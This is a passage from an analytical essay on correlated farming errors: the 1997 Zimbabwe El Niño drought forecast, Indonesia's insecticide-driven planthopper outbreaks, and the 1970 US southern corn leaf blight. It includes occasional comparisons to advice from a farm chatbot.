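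The meeting's statement, published by the US weather and ocean agency NOAA (1997), divides past rainfall into three equal groups: below normal, near normal and above normal. Without a forecast, each has a 33% chance. For Zimbabwe's January–March rains, the forecast was 50% below normal, 35% near normal and 15% above normal, according to an article published by Tudor Rose and written by Anthony Patt, who later studied forecast use there. The forecasters therefore gave a dry season the same chance as normal and wet seasons combined. They also warned that local conditions could differ and that they did not know how far north the driest area would extend.

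Farmers heard little about the forecast's uncertainty. The press wrote of the "mother of all El Niños" and predicted catastrophic crop failures. Patt (2001) found in *Understanding uncertainty* that extension officers in Zimbabwe also turned probabilities into definite predictions to avoid confusing farmers. Many farmers took the 1997 forecast to mean that there would be no rain.

Patt and his colleagues later tested whether farmers could use probabilities, with almost 100 smallholders from seven Zimbabwean communities. Farmers bet on a roulette wheel marked "good rains" and "drought". A bet on maize paid 5 Zimbabwe dollars in good rains and nothing in a drought, while millet paid 3 dollars in good rains and 2 in a drought. If the chance of drought is d, the average payouts are

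maize: 5(1 − d)

millet: 3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d.

The two are equal when d is 50%, which was the chance of below-normal rain in the 1997 forecast. The researchers invented these payouts, and below-normal rain is not always a drought, but the game shows how much the retelling matters. At 50%, farmers would probably divide between the two crops, as with the monsoon odds, but if they hear that drought is certain, they should all plant millet. Farmers in the experiment changed their bets when the researchers changed the odds, so the officers who simplified the forecast had probably underestimated farmers.

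### How much rain fell

Accounts of the rainfall differ. Patt describes Zimbabwe's summer rains as near normal, but Orlove and Tosteson put the whole season at 70–75% of the average. For the region, Lyon and Mason (2009), in *The 1997/98 Summer Rainfall Season in Southern Africa. Part II*, measured how much of the land south of 15°S had rainfall in the driest third of past years. Only 18% did in January–March 1998, compared with about 33% in an ordinary season and about 52% in earlier El Niños.

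These figures cover different places and months. In Zimbabwe, January was very wet, but December, a critical month for crops, was very dry, and almost no rain fell in April. A January–March measure leaves out both dry months. If rainfall over the full season was 25–30% below average, the season was probably in the driest third of past years, which forecasters had rated the most likely outcome. The warning was wrong for much of southern Africa but may have been about right for parts of Zimbabwe. *Current and potential use of climate forecasts for resource-poor farmers in Zimbabwe* (Phillips, Makaudze and Unganai, 2001) reports a survey of smallholders in which farmers in the drier zones were the most likely to consider the forecast correct.

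### How much less farmers planted

The best regional comparison is the *Mid-Season Review of Crop Production and Food Supply Situation in Southern Africa*, which two UN food agencies, FAO and WFP, published in March 1998, before the harvest.

| Country | Planted area compared with the previous year | Reasons given | Outlook in March 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 25–30% lower | Late rains and repeated drought warnings | Crops in fairly good condition, poor harvest likely in the south |
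| South Africa | Maize about 12% lower | Drought warning and irregular rains | Slightly more maize than the country needs |
| Swaziland | Maize slightly lower | Some farmers switched crops | Generally good |
| Botswana | Much lower | Late rains | Dependent on rain in March and April |
| Lesotho | About two-thirds lower in early January, with more planted later | Dry start to the season | Harvest 25–30% lower |
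| Mozambique | Similar or higher | None | Near-normal harvest |

Planting fell sharply in Botswana and Lesotho, where FAO/WFP blamed the weather and did not mention the forecast. Planting held up in Mozambique, where the rains came early in the south. This suggests that late rain caused much of the damage that people later blamed on forecasters. However, the countries also differed in how strongly the forecast pointed to drought and in how many farmers heard it.

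Orlove and Tosteson report that smallholders in Zimbabwe's communal areas, where most of the country's small farms are, planted 20–30% less land than average and that their yields fell by about 40%. If both figures are right, the harvest was roughly 42–48% of normal (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48). If they had planted the usual area and got the same yields, it would have been about 60%. The smaller planted area therefore accounts for a loss of roughly 12–18% of a normal harvest, or about a quarter to a third of the total shortfall.

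The forecast caused only part of this loss, because late rain also reduced planting and farmers probably left their worst land unplanted. But the forecast may also explain some of the fall in yields, which Orlove and Tosteson attribute partly to a switch to drought-tolerant varieties and partly to farmers using less fertiliser and other inputs. The forecast probably made a poor harvest noticeably worse, but there is no good evidence that it was the main cause.

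The survey by Phillips and colleagues also makes it harder to blame the forecast for most of the loss. Almost all the farmers in the survey made their own predictions from traditional signs, and these generally agreed with the official forecast. Most farmers did not act on the forecast even when they expected a dry season. Planted area could still have fallen a lot if a minority cut back heavily. For example, if four farmers in ten each left half their land unplanted, the total would fall by 20%. Others may have planted less because they had no choice.

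Some of the official advice was good, and farmers who planted early, as the government recommended, often had adequate yields. Large commercial farmers planted early, chose drought-tolerant crops and stored fodder, and had few losses. They also had better land, and some could read international forecasts online. Smallholders told researchers that they would have done better with advice to stagger their planting dates. Staggered planting would also have limited the damage from a wrong forecast, since part of each farmer's crop would have caught the rain whenever it came.

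### How lenders spread the error

The forecast could affect even farmers who doubted it if they needed loans to buy seed. Banks in Zimbabwe reduced lending because they feared that farmers would be unable to repay after a drought. Neither Patt nor Orlove and Tosteson give a figure for the loans withheld, so it is unclear how much of the fall in planting came from reduced lending. Banks may also have been cautious because the currency had lost almost 70% of its value against the dollar in late 1997.

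Banks may respond to a drought forecast more strongly than farmers do. A farmer might reasonably accept a 50% risk of a dry season, but a bank with thousands of farm loans in one region would face most of its defaults in the same year, so it has reason to cut lending even when most of its borrowers would be right to plant. If the drought had come, though, the banks' caution would have spared some families from owing money on a failed crop.

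The effect on error correlation could be large. Suppose a forecast is wrong and three farmers in ten follow it. If two-fifths of the others need credit and no bank will lend, another 28% of all farmers also fail to plant, for a total of 58%. Under the illustrative loss formula from the beginning, each victim's loss rises from 4 units to 6.8, and the total loss more than triples. Surveys of how many farmers trust a forecast would not count these additional victims, who include people who had judged the forecast correctly or had never heard it.

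*Review of Seasonal Climate Forecasting for Agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Hansen, Mason and colleagues, 2011) identifies an opportunity to use forecasts to coordinate the supply of credit and farm inputs. This could help smallholders, who often cannot act on a forecast because the local shop has not stocked the right seed. It would also mean banks and seed dealers all planned for the same weather, so a farmer who disagreed with the forecast would find it harder to act differently.

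### Grain reserves and exports

Governments had a safer way to act on the forecast. Zimbabwe's Grain Marketing Board set aside enough grain for five months and created a fund to import another three months' supply. If no drought comes, a government can sell or store the grain and lose only the cost of storage and of the money tied up, but a farmer who leaves a field empty cannot recover the season. A 50% chance of a dry year can therefore justify a large reserve even if it doesn't justify a large cut in planting.

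The reserve proved useful even without a severe drought. Prices of maize meal and other consumer goods rose by up to 40% in January 1998, mainly because the currency had fallen, and riots broke out in the capital. The government then released part of its reserve to stabilise prices.

The region's trade figures show how a shared warning can reduce the help available from neighbours. FAO/WFP expected cereal production to fall by only 8%, to 19.8 million tonnes, but exports to fall by about two-thirds, from 1.9 million to 650,000 tonnes. South Africa and Zimbabwe, the region's usual suppliers, had both planted less and so had less to sell to countries short of food. These estimates were provisional, and production in 1997 had been relatively good, but they fit the earlier argument that losses grow more steeply once a shock reaches the places that would normally help.

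### Average output and yearly swings

Even a forecast that is usually right can make the national harvest less stable. Phillips, Deane and colleagues (2002), in *Implications of farm-level response to seasonal climate forecasts for aggregate grain production*, examined how individual farmers' responses would affect Zimbabwe's total grain production. The reason that the average and the yearly swings can both rise is simple. If A is the planted area and Y the yield per hectare, average output is

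E(AY) = E(A)E(Y) + Cov(A, Y).

A good forecast leads farmers to plant more in wet years, when yields are high, and less in dry years. The covariance between planted area and yield is then positive, so average output rises even if farmers plant no more land overall. But harvests become larger in good years and smaller in bad ones.

The table uses an invented example, separate from the 2002 study, in which dry, normal and wet years are equally likely. With the usual area and seed, the harvest is 0.5 in a dry year, 1 in a normal year and 1.5 in a wet year. In the second and third rows, everyone plants a quarter less when the forecast is dry and a quarter more when it is wet. In the last row, everyone plants the usual area but correctly switches to a drought-tolerant variety before dry years, which raises the harvest in those years to 0.7.

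| How farmers respond | Average harvest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Change the area, forecast always right | 1.08 | 0.62 |
| Change the area, forecast no better than chance | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Change the variety, forecast always right | 1.07 | 0.33 |

If farmers respond by changing the planted area, a perfect forecast raises the average harvest by 8% and its standard deviation by about half. These larger swings do little harm if the country can store grain from good years, but a poor country with little storage may face worse shortages in dry years. Changing the crop variety raises the average almost as much and makes harvests steadier. Smallholders in Zimbabwe did both, but the cut in area caused the most resentment afterwards.

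### Was the forecast wrong?

Roger Blench, in a 1999 briefing for the British think tank ODI, pointed out that no single season can disprove a forecast that gives some chance to every outcome. The 1997 forecasters could say that they had given near-normal rain a 35% chance, slightly more than the 33% it would have had without any forecast.

One way to judge such a forecast is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. If Zimbabwe's January–March rainfall was near normal, the score is

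0.50² + 0.65² + 0.15² = 0.695.

Lower scores are better. A forecast made with no information, giving each outcome a one-third chance, would have scored 0.667. The actual forecast did slightly worse, a very minor failure for one that caused so much anger. If the season had been dry, the same forecast would have scored 0.395.

Forecasters could probably not have done much better. Lyon and Mason (2007), in *The 1997-98 summer rainfall season in southern Africa. Part I*, found that both past El Niños and climate models had pointed to a higher risk of drought. Their 2009 study gave three atmospheric models the sea temperatures that later occurred, which no forecaster could have known. Only 3 of 58 runs produced a dry area as small as the one observed. Three other models, which also simulated the ocean, did so in 3 of 27 runs. None of the six models reproduced the unusually strong low-pressure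 system over Angola that helped bring the rain. The season may have been unpredictable, or the models may all have had the same weakness, in which case combining them would not have helped.

The defence holds for the Kadoma forecast but not for the message that farmers received. Someone who tells farmers that the rains will fail makes a prediction that one season can refute. The defence also requires a long record of forecasts. Over ten seasons, each with a 50% chance of being dry, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see two or fewer dry seasons about 5% of the time.

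### Trust after the missed drought

Farmers judged the forecasts before there was a long record to go on. A leader of the Zimbabwe Farmers' Union, which represents smallholders, said the forecasts had caused "overwhelming panic in the farming fraternity". Orlove and Tosteson thought the experience might have left smallholders less willing to heed later warnings. Patt writes that one perceived error can reduce trust for years, and that some farmers came to see forecasts as serving bankers who restricted credit. The forecasters were unlucky again in January–March 1999, when they predicted above-average rain in the region but rainfall was below average. If they had given the favoured outcome a 50% chance in both years, there would have been a 25% chance of two misses in a row.

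Hansen and colleagues report that interest in seasonal forecasting in Africa rose after 1997–98 but had faded by 2011, and that few smallholders used the forecasts. Their review gives several reasons, including forecasts that farmers could not get, understand or act on, so the failed 1997–98 forecast was probably only one cause.

Withholding forecasts would not have been a better policy. In *Cognition, Caution, and Credibility*, Suarez and Patt argue from their work in Zimbabwe that people tend to overestimate the dangers of forecasts and so communicate too little. In Patt's later workshops, farmers discussed the probabilities with advisers and compared them with the signs they themselves used to predict rain. Those who then chose to use the forecast did better in 2002–03 and 2003–04, although they may also have differed from the other farmers in skill or money.

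The warnings before a later El Niño proved correct. Drought cut Zimbabwe's maize production by more than half in 2024, according to InDepthNews' *El Nino forecasts can give early warning of crop failures*. The Famine Early Warning System, which had helped spread the 1997 alert, had warned of the possible effects more than a year before that harvest.

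## Pesticide advice and rice planthoppers in Indonesia

Advice about pests can change the number of pests, whereas the forecasters at Kadoma had no effect on the rain. During the 1970s and 1980s, Indonesia's government told millions of rice farmers to spray insecticide on a fixed schedule. The spraying caused brown planthoppers, which had seldom troubled the farmers before, to multiply, and officials responded by recommending more insecticide. This advice did harm for more than a decade, while the southern African forecast misled people for one season.

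### One package for every farm

Farmers had good reason to trust the advice to spray, because it came from a programme that mostly worked. BIMAS (short for "mass guidance" in Indonesian) began in the mid-1960s, when food was scarce, and supplied farmers with high-yielding seed, fertiliser and insecticide on credit. Rice output grew by more than 5% a year from 1966 to 1983 (Resosudarmo and Yamazaki, 2011, *Training and Visit (T&V) Extension vs. Farmer Field School*). Indonesia had been the world's largest rice importer, but by 1984 it was self-sufficient in rice.

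Thorburn (2015), in *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*, describes blanket recommendations for the whole rice-growing area, which had farmers spray on a fixed schedule whether or not they had seen pests. By 1984 some 14,000 fieldworkers were visiting groups of 16 "contact farmers" every two weeks, and each group had to pass the message on to another 160 to 320 farmers. Even if each fieldworker had only one group, the network would have included 2.5 to 4.7 million farmers.

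The seed was nearly as uniform. By 1984, two varieties with the same gene for planthopper resistance covered about half of Central Java's rice land, according to *How Rice Farmers Clean Up the Environment, Conserve Biodiversity, Raise More Food* (Kenmore, 1991). Kenmore led FAO's programme on rice pests, so he had a stake in the policy that later replaced calendar spraying.

The government also made spraying cheap and hard to refuse. It paid 85% of the cost of insecticide. Thorburn puts the yearly bill at $50 million in the 1970s and more than $150 million in the mid-1980s, while Kenmore puts the mid-1980s figure at over $128 million. Farmers who bought seed on credit had to take the whole package, including insecticide. In some areas, village officials cut down the crops of farmers who had not planted the latest varieties, or the army forced farmers to plant them. According to Resosudarmo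 and Yamazaki, pesticide companies kept senior agriculture officials and retired generals on their payrolls.

### How spraying multiplied the pest

The brown planthopper is about 3 mm long and sucks sap from rice plants. In large numbers it turns whole fields brown and kills them. A female lays 200 to 400 eggs, and a generation takes 22 days, but in an unsprayed tropical paddy few of the offspring survive to breed. A small predatory bug sucks the eggs dry, and spiders eat the young and adults. Thorburn explains that these predators become numerous early in the season by eating harmless insects, so they are already in the field when the planthoppers arrive.

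A broad-spectrum insecticide, which kills many kinds of insect, removes this protection. It kills the predators along with the adult planthoppers, but it does not reach the planthopper eggs inside the leaf sheaths. The eggs then hatch in a field with few predators. Kenmore reports that planthopper survival rises more than tenfold.

Suppose each female planthopper lays 300 eggs, half of them female. The population stays level if one egg in 150 survives to breed. If survival rises tenfold, each generation is ten times as large as the last, and the population grows a hundredfold in two generations. Kenmore reports populations multiplying hundreds of times over within a single crop, and compares spraying an outbreak to "pouring kerosene on a housefire".

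Some experiments suggest that the loss of predators was not the main cause. In 1978, Heinrichs, Aquino and colleagues at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), which had bred many of the new varieties, sprayed small plots in the Philippines at different stages of the crop. *Resurgence of Nilaparvata lugens (Stål) Populations as Influenced by Method and Timing* (1982) reports that a single spray made no significant difference, but two sprays, 50 and 65 days after transplanting, caused a huge rebound in planthoppers. Plots sprayed four times with one insecticide had 1,900 young planthoppers per clump of rice. These plots had 34 times as many eggs as unsprayed plots but only five times as many adults, so each adult had apparently produced about seven times as many eggs. The researchers concluded that the chemicals made planthoppers breed faster, and that this mattered more than the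 loss of predators.

Calendar spraying was a mistake whether it increased planthopper numbers mainly by making the insects breed faster or by killing their predators. If faster breeding was the main cause, a farmer's own spraying did much of the damage. The loss of predators would matter more when the neighbours sprayed too.

### What changed when everyone sprayed

The experimental plots measured 30 to 45 square metres, so one farmer's repeated spraying could cause an outbreak even if the neighbours did not spray. A farmer who ignored the advice could presumably avoid part of the harm. Kenmore cites a survey from a Sri Lankan outbreak in 1989–90 that supports this. Farmers trained to spray only when necessary had planthoppers on 19% of their land and harvested 4.7 tonnes per hectare, compared with 49% and 3.5 tonnes for untrained farmers. The trained farmers may, however, have been more skilled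 to begin with.

Small-plot trials cannot show all the harm from spraying. Predators can return to one sprayed field from neighboring unsprayed fields, but not if the whole district has sprayed. This may be why Heinrichs and colleagues found little effect from early sprays, whereas IRRI's magazine, Rice Today, reports that early-season preventive sprays make outbreaks ten times more likely. Planthoppers also fly, so a rebound on one farm can spread to the next.

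Mass planting of the same seed created another problem that no farmer could have caused alone. In 1977 the government began widely distributing IR26, a variety that planthoppers disliked. A few insects could feed on it anyway, and they multiplied until, within three seasons, planthoppers in most of East and Central Java could eat it. Thorburn says spraying speeds up this adaptation because the insects that can eat a new variety multiply quickly when their predators are gone. The next resistant varieties remained effective until about 1985.

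Universal spraying also hid the mistake, because comparing neighbouring farms does not reveal damage that they all suffer equally. The same is true of falling crop prices. If pests increase even after everyone has sprayed, each farmer has an obvious reason to spray again.

Suppose that one extra spray this season changes the number of planthoppers by c, and that farmers add k sprays next season for each extra planthopper they see. One extra spray this season then becomes

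1 + kc

extra sprays next season. If spraying works, c is negative and a moderate response soon dies away. If it backfires, c is positive and the number grows every season. With kc at 0.2, it doubles in four seasons. Spraying more when pests increase is therefore sensible in the first case and disastrous in the second, and a farmer with no unsprayed field to look at can't easily tell which case applies.

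### From the first evidence to the decree

The table combines the accounts by Kenmore, Thorburn, and Resosudarmo and Yamazaki.

| Date | Evidence | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–71 | Surveys in West Java find ten times as many planthoppers where farmers spray | Continued promotion of insecticide |
| 1975 | Sharp rise in infestation, after direct insecticide subsidies begin | Spraying from aircraft in 1976 |
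| 1976–77 | Largest loss to planthoppers on record | Mass distribution of IR26 |
| 1978–79 | Indonesian scientists warn against relying only on insecticide | Larger subsidies, while foreign consultants call for more insecticide |
| 1985–86 | Planthoppers destroy 200,000 to 275,000 hectares of rice | Presidential decree in November 1986 |

The decree came about 15 years after the first field evidence and seven or eight years after the scientists' warnings. The early surveys did not prove that spraying was to blame, because farmers with more insects may have sprayed more. The 1978 plot experiments largely removed that doubt.

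Estimates of the rice lost in 1976–77 differ. Kenmore gives more than a million tonnes, enough to feed 2.5 million people. Resosudarmo and Yamazaki give 364,500 tonnes of milled rice from more than 450,000 hectares, enough for three million people for a year. Kenmore's figures imply 400 kg of rice per person, while Resosudarmo and Yamazaki's imply about 120 kg, a more plausible amount for one person to eat in a year. Kenmore may have counted unmilled rice, which weighs more, but that would explain only part of the difference.

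Senior officials were slow to learn how bad the second outbreak was. Thorburn describes how local staff understated crop damage to avoid embarrassing their superiors, so the figures shrank at each level of the ministry. President Suharto learned the extent of the damage only after farmers from his home village appealed to his brother. Money also influenced the change of policy. According to a case study from the UN Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the 1986 oil shock strained the budget and helped push the government to cut farm support.

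### The ban and its results

On 5 November 1986, President Suharto banned 57 insecticide products on rice but not on other crops (Presiden Republik Indonesia, 1986). The decree lists resurgence, the growth of a pest population after spraying, as one of the reasons. Farmers could still spray rice with ten products, which contained four active ingredients, but only when other methods had failed and there were enough pests to justify the cost. The decree also ordered farmers in affected areas to plant resistant rice. It does not mention the pesticide subsidy, which the government removed in steps by 1989. Removing an 85% subsidy raises the price to farmers almost sevenfold if nothing else changes.

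Kenmore reports that farmers cut their spraying from more than four times a season to fewer than 2.5. By 1990 national pesticide production had fallen by more than half and the planthopper's range had shrunk steadily. Rice output had risen by 12%, or slightly less than 3% a year, which was slower than under BIMAS in its best years. The figures are good evidence that farmers had not needed so much insecticide, but not that using less raised harvests. New resistant seed probably also explains some of the planthopper's decline.

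This episode supports the argument that a central body can correct a central mistake. The correction came late, but it changed practice across the country within a few years. It also led to a new shared error, when the government recommended the rice variety IR64 to defeat the planthopper. In 1990 another pest, the white stemborer, attacked 13,000 hectares in West Java, and farmers who had followed the recommendation suffered much more damage than those who had kept an older variety. The journalist Elizabeth Pisani reported at the time that ministers were reconsidering the 1986 ban. They kept it, and hundreds of thousands of people collected the stemborer's eggs by hand. The next year the stemborer damaged fewer than 1,000 hectares.

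### Teaching farmers to judge for themselves

The government first tried to teach the new policy through the old system of visits. This effort used up its budget in seven months and reached less than a tenth of the 10,300 farmers it was meant to reach. In 1989 the government began farmer field schools instead. At each school, about 25 farmers met every week for a season and compared a plot sprayed on the ministry's schedule with one they managed using their own judgment. They put netting over rice plants to watch which insects ate which. Kenmore reports that graduates cut their spraying from 2.2 times a season to 0.8.

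A longer study, *Sending Farmers Back to School* (Feder, Murgai and Quizon, 2003), found no such effect. From 1991 to 1999, it followed 112 graduates, 156 of their neighbours and 52 farmers in villages without a school. Yields fell and spending on pesticide rose in all three groups, and the schools made no significant difference to either. The graduates had been improving faster than other farmers before their training, so simple comparisons would have overstated the schools' effect. With only 52 farmers in the comparison group, though, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

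Resosudarmo and Yamazaki think that both findings may be right, and that graduates did better at first but then went back to routine spraying. Feder and colleagues suggest that training got worse as the programme grew, and that pests from untrained neighbours' fields may have reinvaded the graduates' land. If pests did reinvade, farmers who were the only ones in their village to stop spraying would have gained less than if the whole village had stopped.

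The schools cannot have caused much of the national fall in pesticide use, because they had trained only about 100,000 of some 20 million rice farmers by the end of 1991 and had reached only about 5% by 1999. The ban, the end of the subsidy and the change in official advice must have caused most of it.

### Advice without subsidies or soldiers

A chatbot cannot pay for insecticide, withhold a loan or send soldiers, so its advice should have much less effect than BIMAS did. No study separates the effect of BIMAS's advice from that of its money and pressure, but two episodes provide some evidence. Around 1970 the government hired foreign companies to spray rice from aircraft. Despite official backing, the scheme collapsed because the price was too high and farmers refused to pay. The government ended BIMAS's credit scheme in 1984, but the outbreak of 1985–86 still followed. By then farmers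 apparently sprayed without needing tied loans, though insecticide was still very cheap.

Thailand's largest planthopper outbreak, in 1989–90, affected more than 250,000 hectares, although the country had a fairly free market in pesticides. Low import taxes still favoured insecticide, and the government gave it away during outbreaks.

Indonesia's later history is closer to a case of persuasion alone. After the national training programme ended in 1999, the government loosened its controls on pesticide sales. Companies sent their own advisers to villages and offered prizes to customers, and pesticide imports rose from $50 million in 2000 to nearly $300 million in 2012. Planthoppers returned from 2009, and losses in some areas approached or exceeded those of 1985–86. Some local governments were also handing out packages of chemicals again, and Thorburn's account relies partly on small surveys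 and conversations. Still, it suggests that many competing sellers can lead farmers into the same mistake without central instruction.

If a chatbot gave the same bad advice, farmers had to pay full price for the pesticide, and they responded as farmers did to the East African texts, about 2% would follow it, too few to repeat what happened in Java. The share could be higher for pests, because a farmer who asks about planthoppers already wants a remedy, and spraying is easier than inspecting a field every week. Resosudarmo and Yamazaki cite this convenience as one reason field-school graduates returned to routine spraying. A government could also restore much of the pressure BIMAS put on farmers by making seed loans or subsidies depend on following the chatbot's recommendations.

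## The US maize blight of 1970

Indonesian officials told rice farmers what to plant and when to spray. American maize growers had no such orders and bought their seed from dozens of competing companies. But by 1970 most of that seed contained the same inherited component, Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. A fungus that could attack plants with this cytoplasm spread from Florida to Canada in about six months, and the national yield was about a seventh below the forecast.

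### One component in most of the seed

American farmers grow hybrid maize, the offspring of two inbred lines. A maize plant carries pollen in the tassel at its top and seed in the ears lower down, so it can fertilise itself. To produce hybrid seed, a company grows the two lines side by side and stops one from shedding pollen. For decades workers did this by pulling off its tassels.

In the mid-1930s P. C. Mangelsdorf, a researcher in Texas, found maize plants that produced no working pollen, according to *Cytoplasmic sterility in corn*, a note in a newsletter for maize geneticists. The cause was in the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside its nucleus, which maize inherits from the mother plant. Seed companies bred this cytoplasm into their seed-bearing lines so that they no longer had to remove the tassels. A gene from the other parent restored fertility, so the farmer's plants shed pollen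 normally. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85–90% of the maize grown in 1970 contained this cytoplasm.

The crop still looked fairly diverse. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) counts 197 publicly released inbred lines in 1969, although six of them went into the hybrids grown on 71% of the maize area. A farmer who bought three brands to spread the risk could have got three different sets of nuclear genes but the same cytoplasm in all three.

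The other genes gave no protection. In *Interactions of Corn Tissues with Helminthosporium Blight Fungi*, Comstock exposed seedlings to the toxin from the new strain of the fungus. He found no difference in sensitivity among 17 lines with Texas cytoplasm. All 17 were at least 80 times more sensitive than the 45 lines with normal cytoplasm.

The same gene caused both the benefit and the weakness. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* explains that this gene, unique to Texas cytoplasm, makes the plants male-sterile and sensitive to the toxin. Its protein is in the inner membrane of the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. According to *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility*, when certain molecules bind to the protein, it opens pores in the membrane and the cell dies. The fungus's older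 strain, race O, does not make the toxin and had done little damage in the United States. The new strain, race T, makes it, as *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* describes.

### Warnings that did not stop it

*Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle 2001), a history by a critic of the seed industry, traces the first reports to the Philippines. Two breeders there wrote in 1962 and 1965 that the fungus was severely damaging hybrids with Texas cytoplasm. They had seen this damage as early as 1957. Donald Duvick of Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest hybrid maize seed company, replied in 1965 that he knew of no such difference between these hybrids and others in the United States. He suggested that the Philippine climate had made a slight loss of vigour worse.

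In 1963, A. L. Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues tested the claim. They exposed versions of each inbred line with both types of cytoplasm to the fungus and found no difference between them. But their American samples of the fungus did not include race T, so the test could not have revealed the danger. A farm chatbot can likewise pass a test if the questions come from ordinary seasons and its error appears only in an unusual one.

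A second warning came from Wisconsin, where a different fungus was damaging maize. Gayle Worf and Deane Arny of the University of Wisconsin-Madison planted inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm, and only those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. In autumn 1968 Worf advised seed producers to return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. The chief distributor of inbred seed to the trade retorted, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf's 2020 account appears in the university's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). One company, Funk Brothers, did return to normal cytoplasm. Doyle reports that it had noticed in 1968 that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable.

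Plant scientists still disagree about how much blame the industry deserves. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, attributes the epidemic to over-reliance on Texas cytoplasm and warns seed producers never to make a crop so uniform again. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, consider the epidemic an unlucky result of a useful technology rather than a grievous error. Bad luck is a fair description up to about 1965, but it is less convincing after 1968, when a controlled comparison in the United States had linked Texas cytoplasm to susceptibility, though to a different fungus. By the time Hooker's team identified race T, in early 1970, it was too late to change that year's seed.

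### The epidemic and its cost

Observers reported the blight in southern Florida in February 1970. By mid-June it covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi, and by late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. The fungus could produce a new generation every ten days, and the wind carried its spores. Most farmers further north had planted before they knew of the danger. Phil Specht, an Iowa farmer, says in *Crop seeds, part 1* (Heistad, 1984) that he found out one Sunday in August, when a neighbour drove up and said, "the corn is dying".

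The damage varied greatly by region. The table uses figures from *Outlook for Feed* (Clough, 1971), a talk by an economist at the US Department of Agriculture.

| Region | Usual share of the US crop | 1970 crop compared with the 1965–69 average | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, Maryland, Virginia | 4–5% | 20% higher | Little blight |
| Michigan, Minnesota, Wisconsin | 15% | 14% higher | Little blight |
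| Western Corn Belt | Nearly 40% | A little lower | Drought, some blight |
| Ohio, Indiana, Illinois | About a third | About 15% lower | Blight |
| North Carolina, Tennessee, Kentucky, Georgia | 5% | 30% lower | Blight |

In July the department forecast a national yield of 83.1 bushels an acre, but by December it put the yield at 71.7, 14% less. Other estimates of the loss range from 15% to the 25% in AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*. Drought caused part of the shortfall, but dry weather in the west also slowed the fungus, and good harvests in the north hid some of its damage. The total crop was about 700 million bushels below the forecast. Doyle puts the loss at more than a billion bushels, which is hard to reconcile with his own estimate that the blight destroyed 15% of the crop.

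Prices rose before anyone knew the size of the loss. In mid-August, amid rumours that half the crop might fail, maize futures rose 30 cents a bushel in four days. From October to January, farmers received an average of $1.35 a bushel, 25 cents more than a year earlier. At that price, the missing 700 million bushels would have been worth about $950 million, close to the usual loss estimate of $1 billion (about $8 billion today).

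Yet maize growers as a group may not have earned less than in 1969. The harvest fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 billion bushels, but the price rose by 23%, so the crop was worth about $5.5 billion, up from $5.1 billion the year before. As in the earlier example, where a 10% smaller harvest raised farmers' total income, the gain was uneven. A grower in Minnesota had a large crop to sell at a high price. Melvin Pflug, an Indiana farmer who lost about half of his 600 acres, doubted that his maize would cover the fertiliser bill. Farmers who fed maize to livestock paid more for it while pig and poultry prices were falling.

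The country coped easily because it began the season with a billion bushels in store and the government released some of its reserves. Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) quotes a reader who once asked an audience of maize scientists to find the blight year on an undated chart of about 70 years of yields, and nobody could. The drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 cut national yields by more. These comparisons are a reasonable objection to calling 1970 a national catastrophe. But the biologist Garrison Wilkes, whom Doyle quotes, thought that the same failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from maize.

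### Two seasons to replace the seed

The remedy was simple because breeders still had lines with normal cytoplasm, and workers could go back to pulling tassels. Companies grew extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but by spring 1971 they had enough resistant seed for only about 23% of the crop, according to Doyle. They sent much of it to the South, hoping to block the fungus's route north. Many Midwestern farmers got a blend of resistant and susceptible seed, and the north and west, which had escaped the worst of the blight, got mainly susceptible seed. Some farmers paid two or three times the market price for resistant seed.

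The weather then did more than the new seed to prevent a second epidemic. The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt, but Bauer reports that a warm, dry spring let farmers plant early and that cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August slowed the blight. In late August, less than 20% of the monitored maize area had moderate or severe infection. Yields set a record, and *Agricultural Letter 1135* forecast that the price would fall to perhaps $1.05 a bushel. By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone.

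South Africa kept Texas cytoplasm in its breeding programmes after the 1970 US blight and withdrew it only after its own outbreak in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens*.

### The 1972 report, diversity and yield

The epidemic led the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to examine other crops. Its 1972 report, *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*, said the country's maize plants had become "as alike as identical twins". It found most other major crops "impressively uniform genetically and impressively vulnerable". Two varieties made up 96% of the pea acreage, and nine made up 95% of the peanut acreage. The report attributed this uniformity to economic and legal pressures, such as food companies' preference for one type of crop, rather than to careless breeders.

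Duvick, who had discounted the Philippine reports, later examined what had changed. *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* (Duvick, 1984) lists the report's recommendations that farmers grow more varieties of each crop, breeders make those varieties less alike, and the government collect and store more of the world's disappearing seed types. In his 1981 survey, only 5% of maize breeders called genetic vulnerability a serious problem in their crop, compared with 25% of wheat breeders. By Doyle's figures, the six leading maize lines had fallen from 71% of the area to 43% by the mid-1980s. Other researchers objected that new varieties often share ancestors, so more varieties may not mean more diversity.

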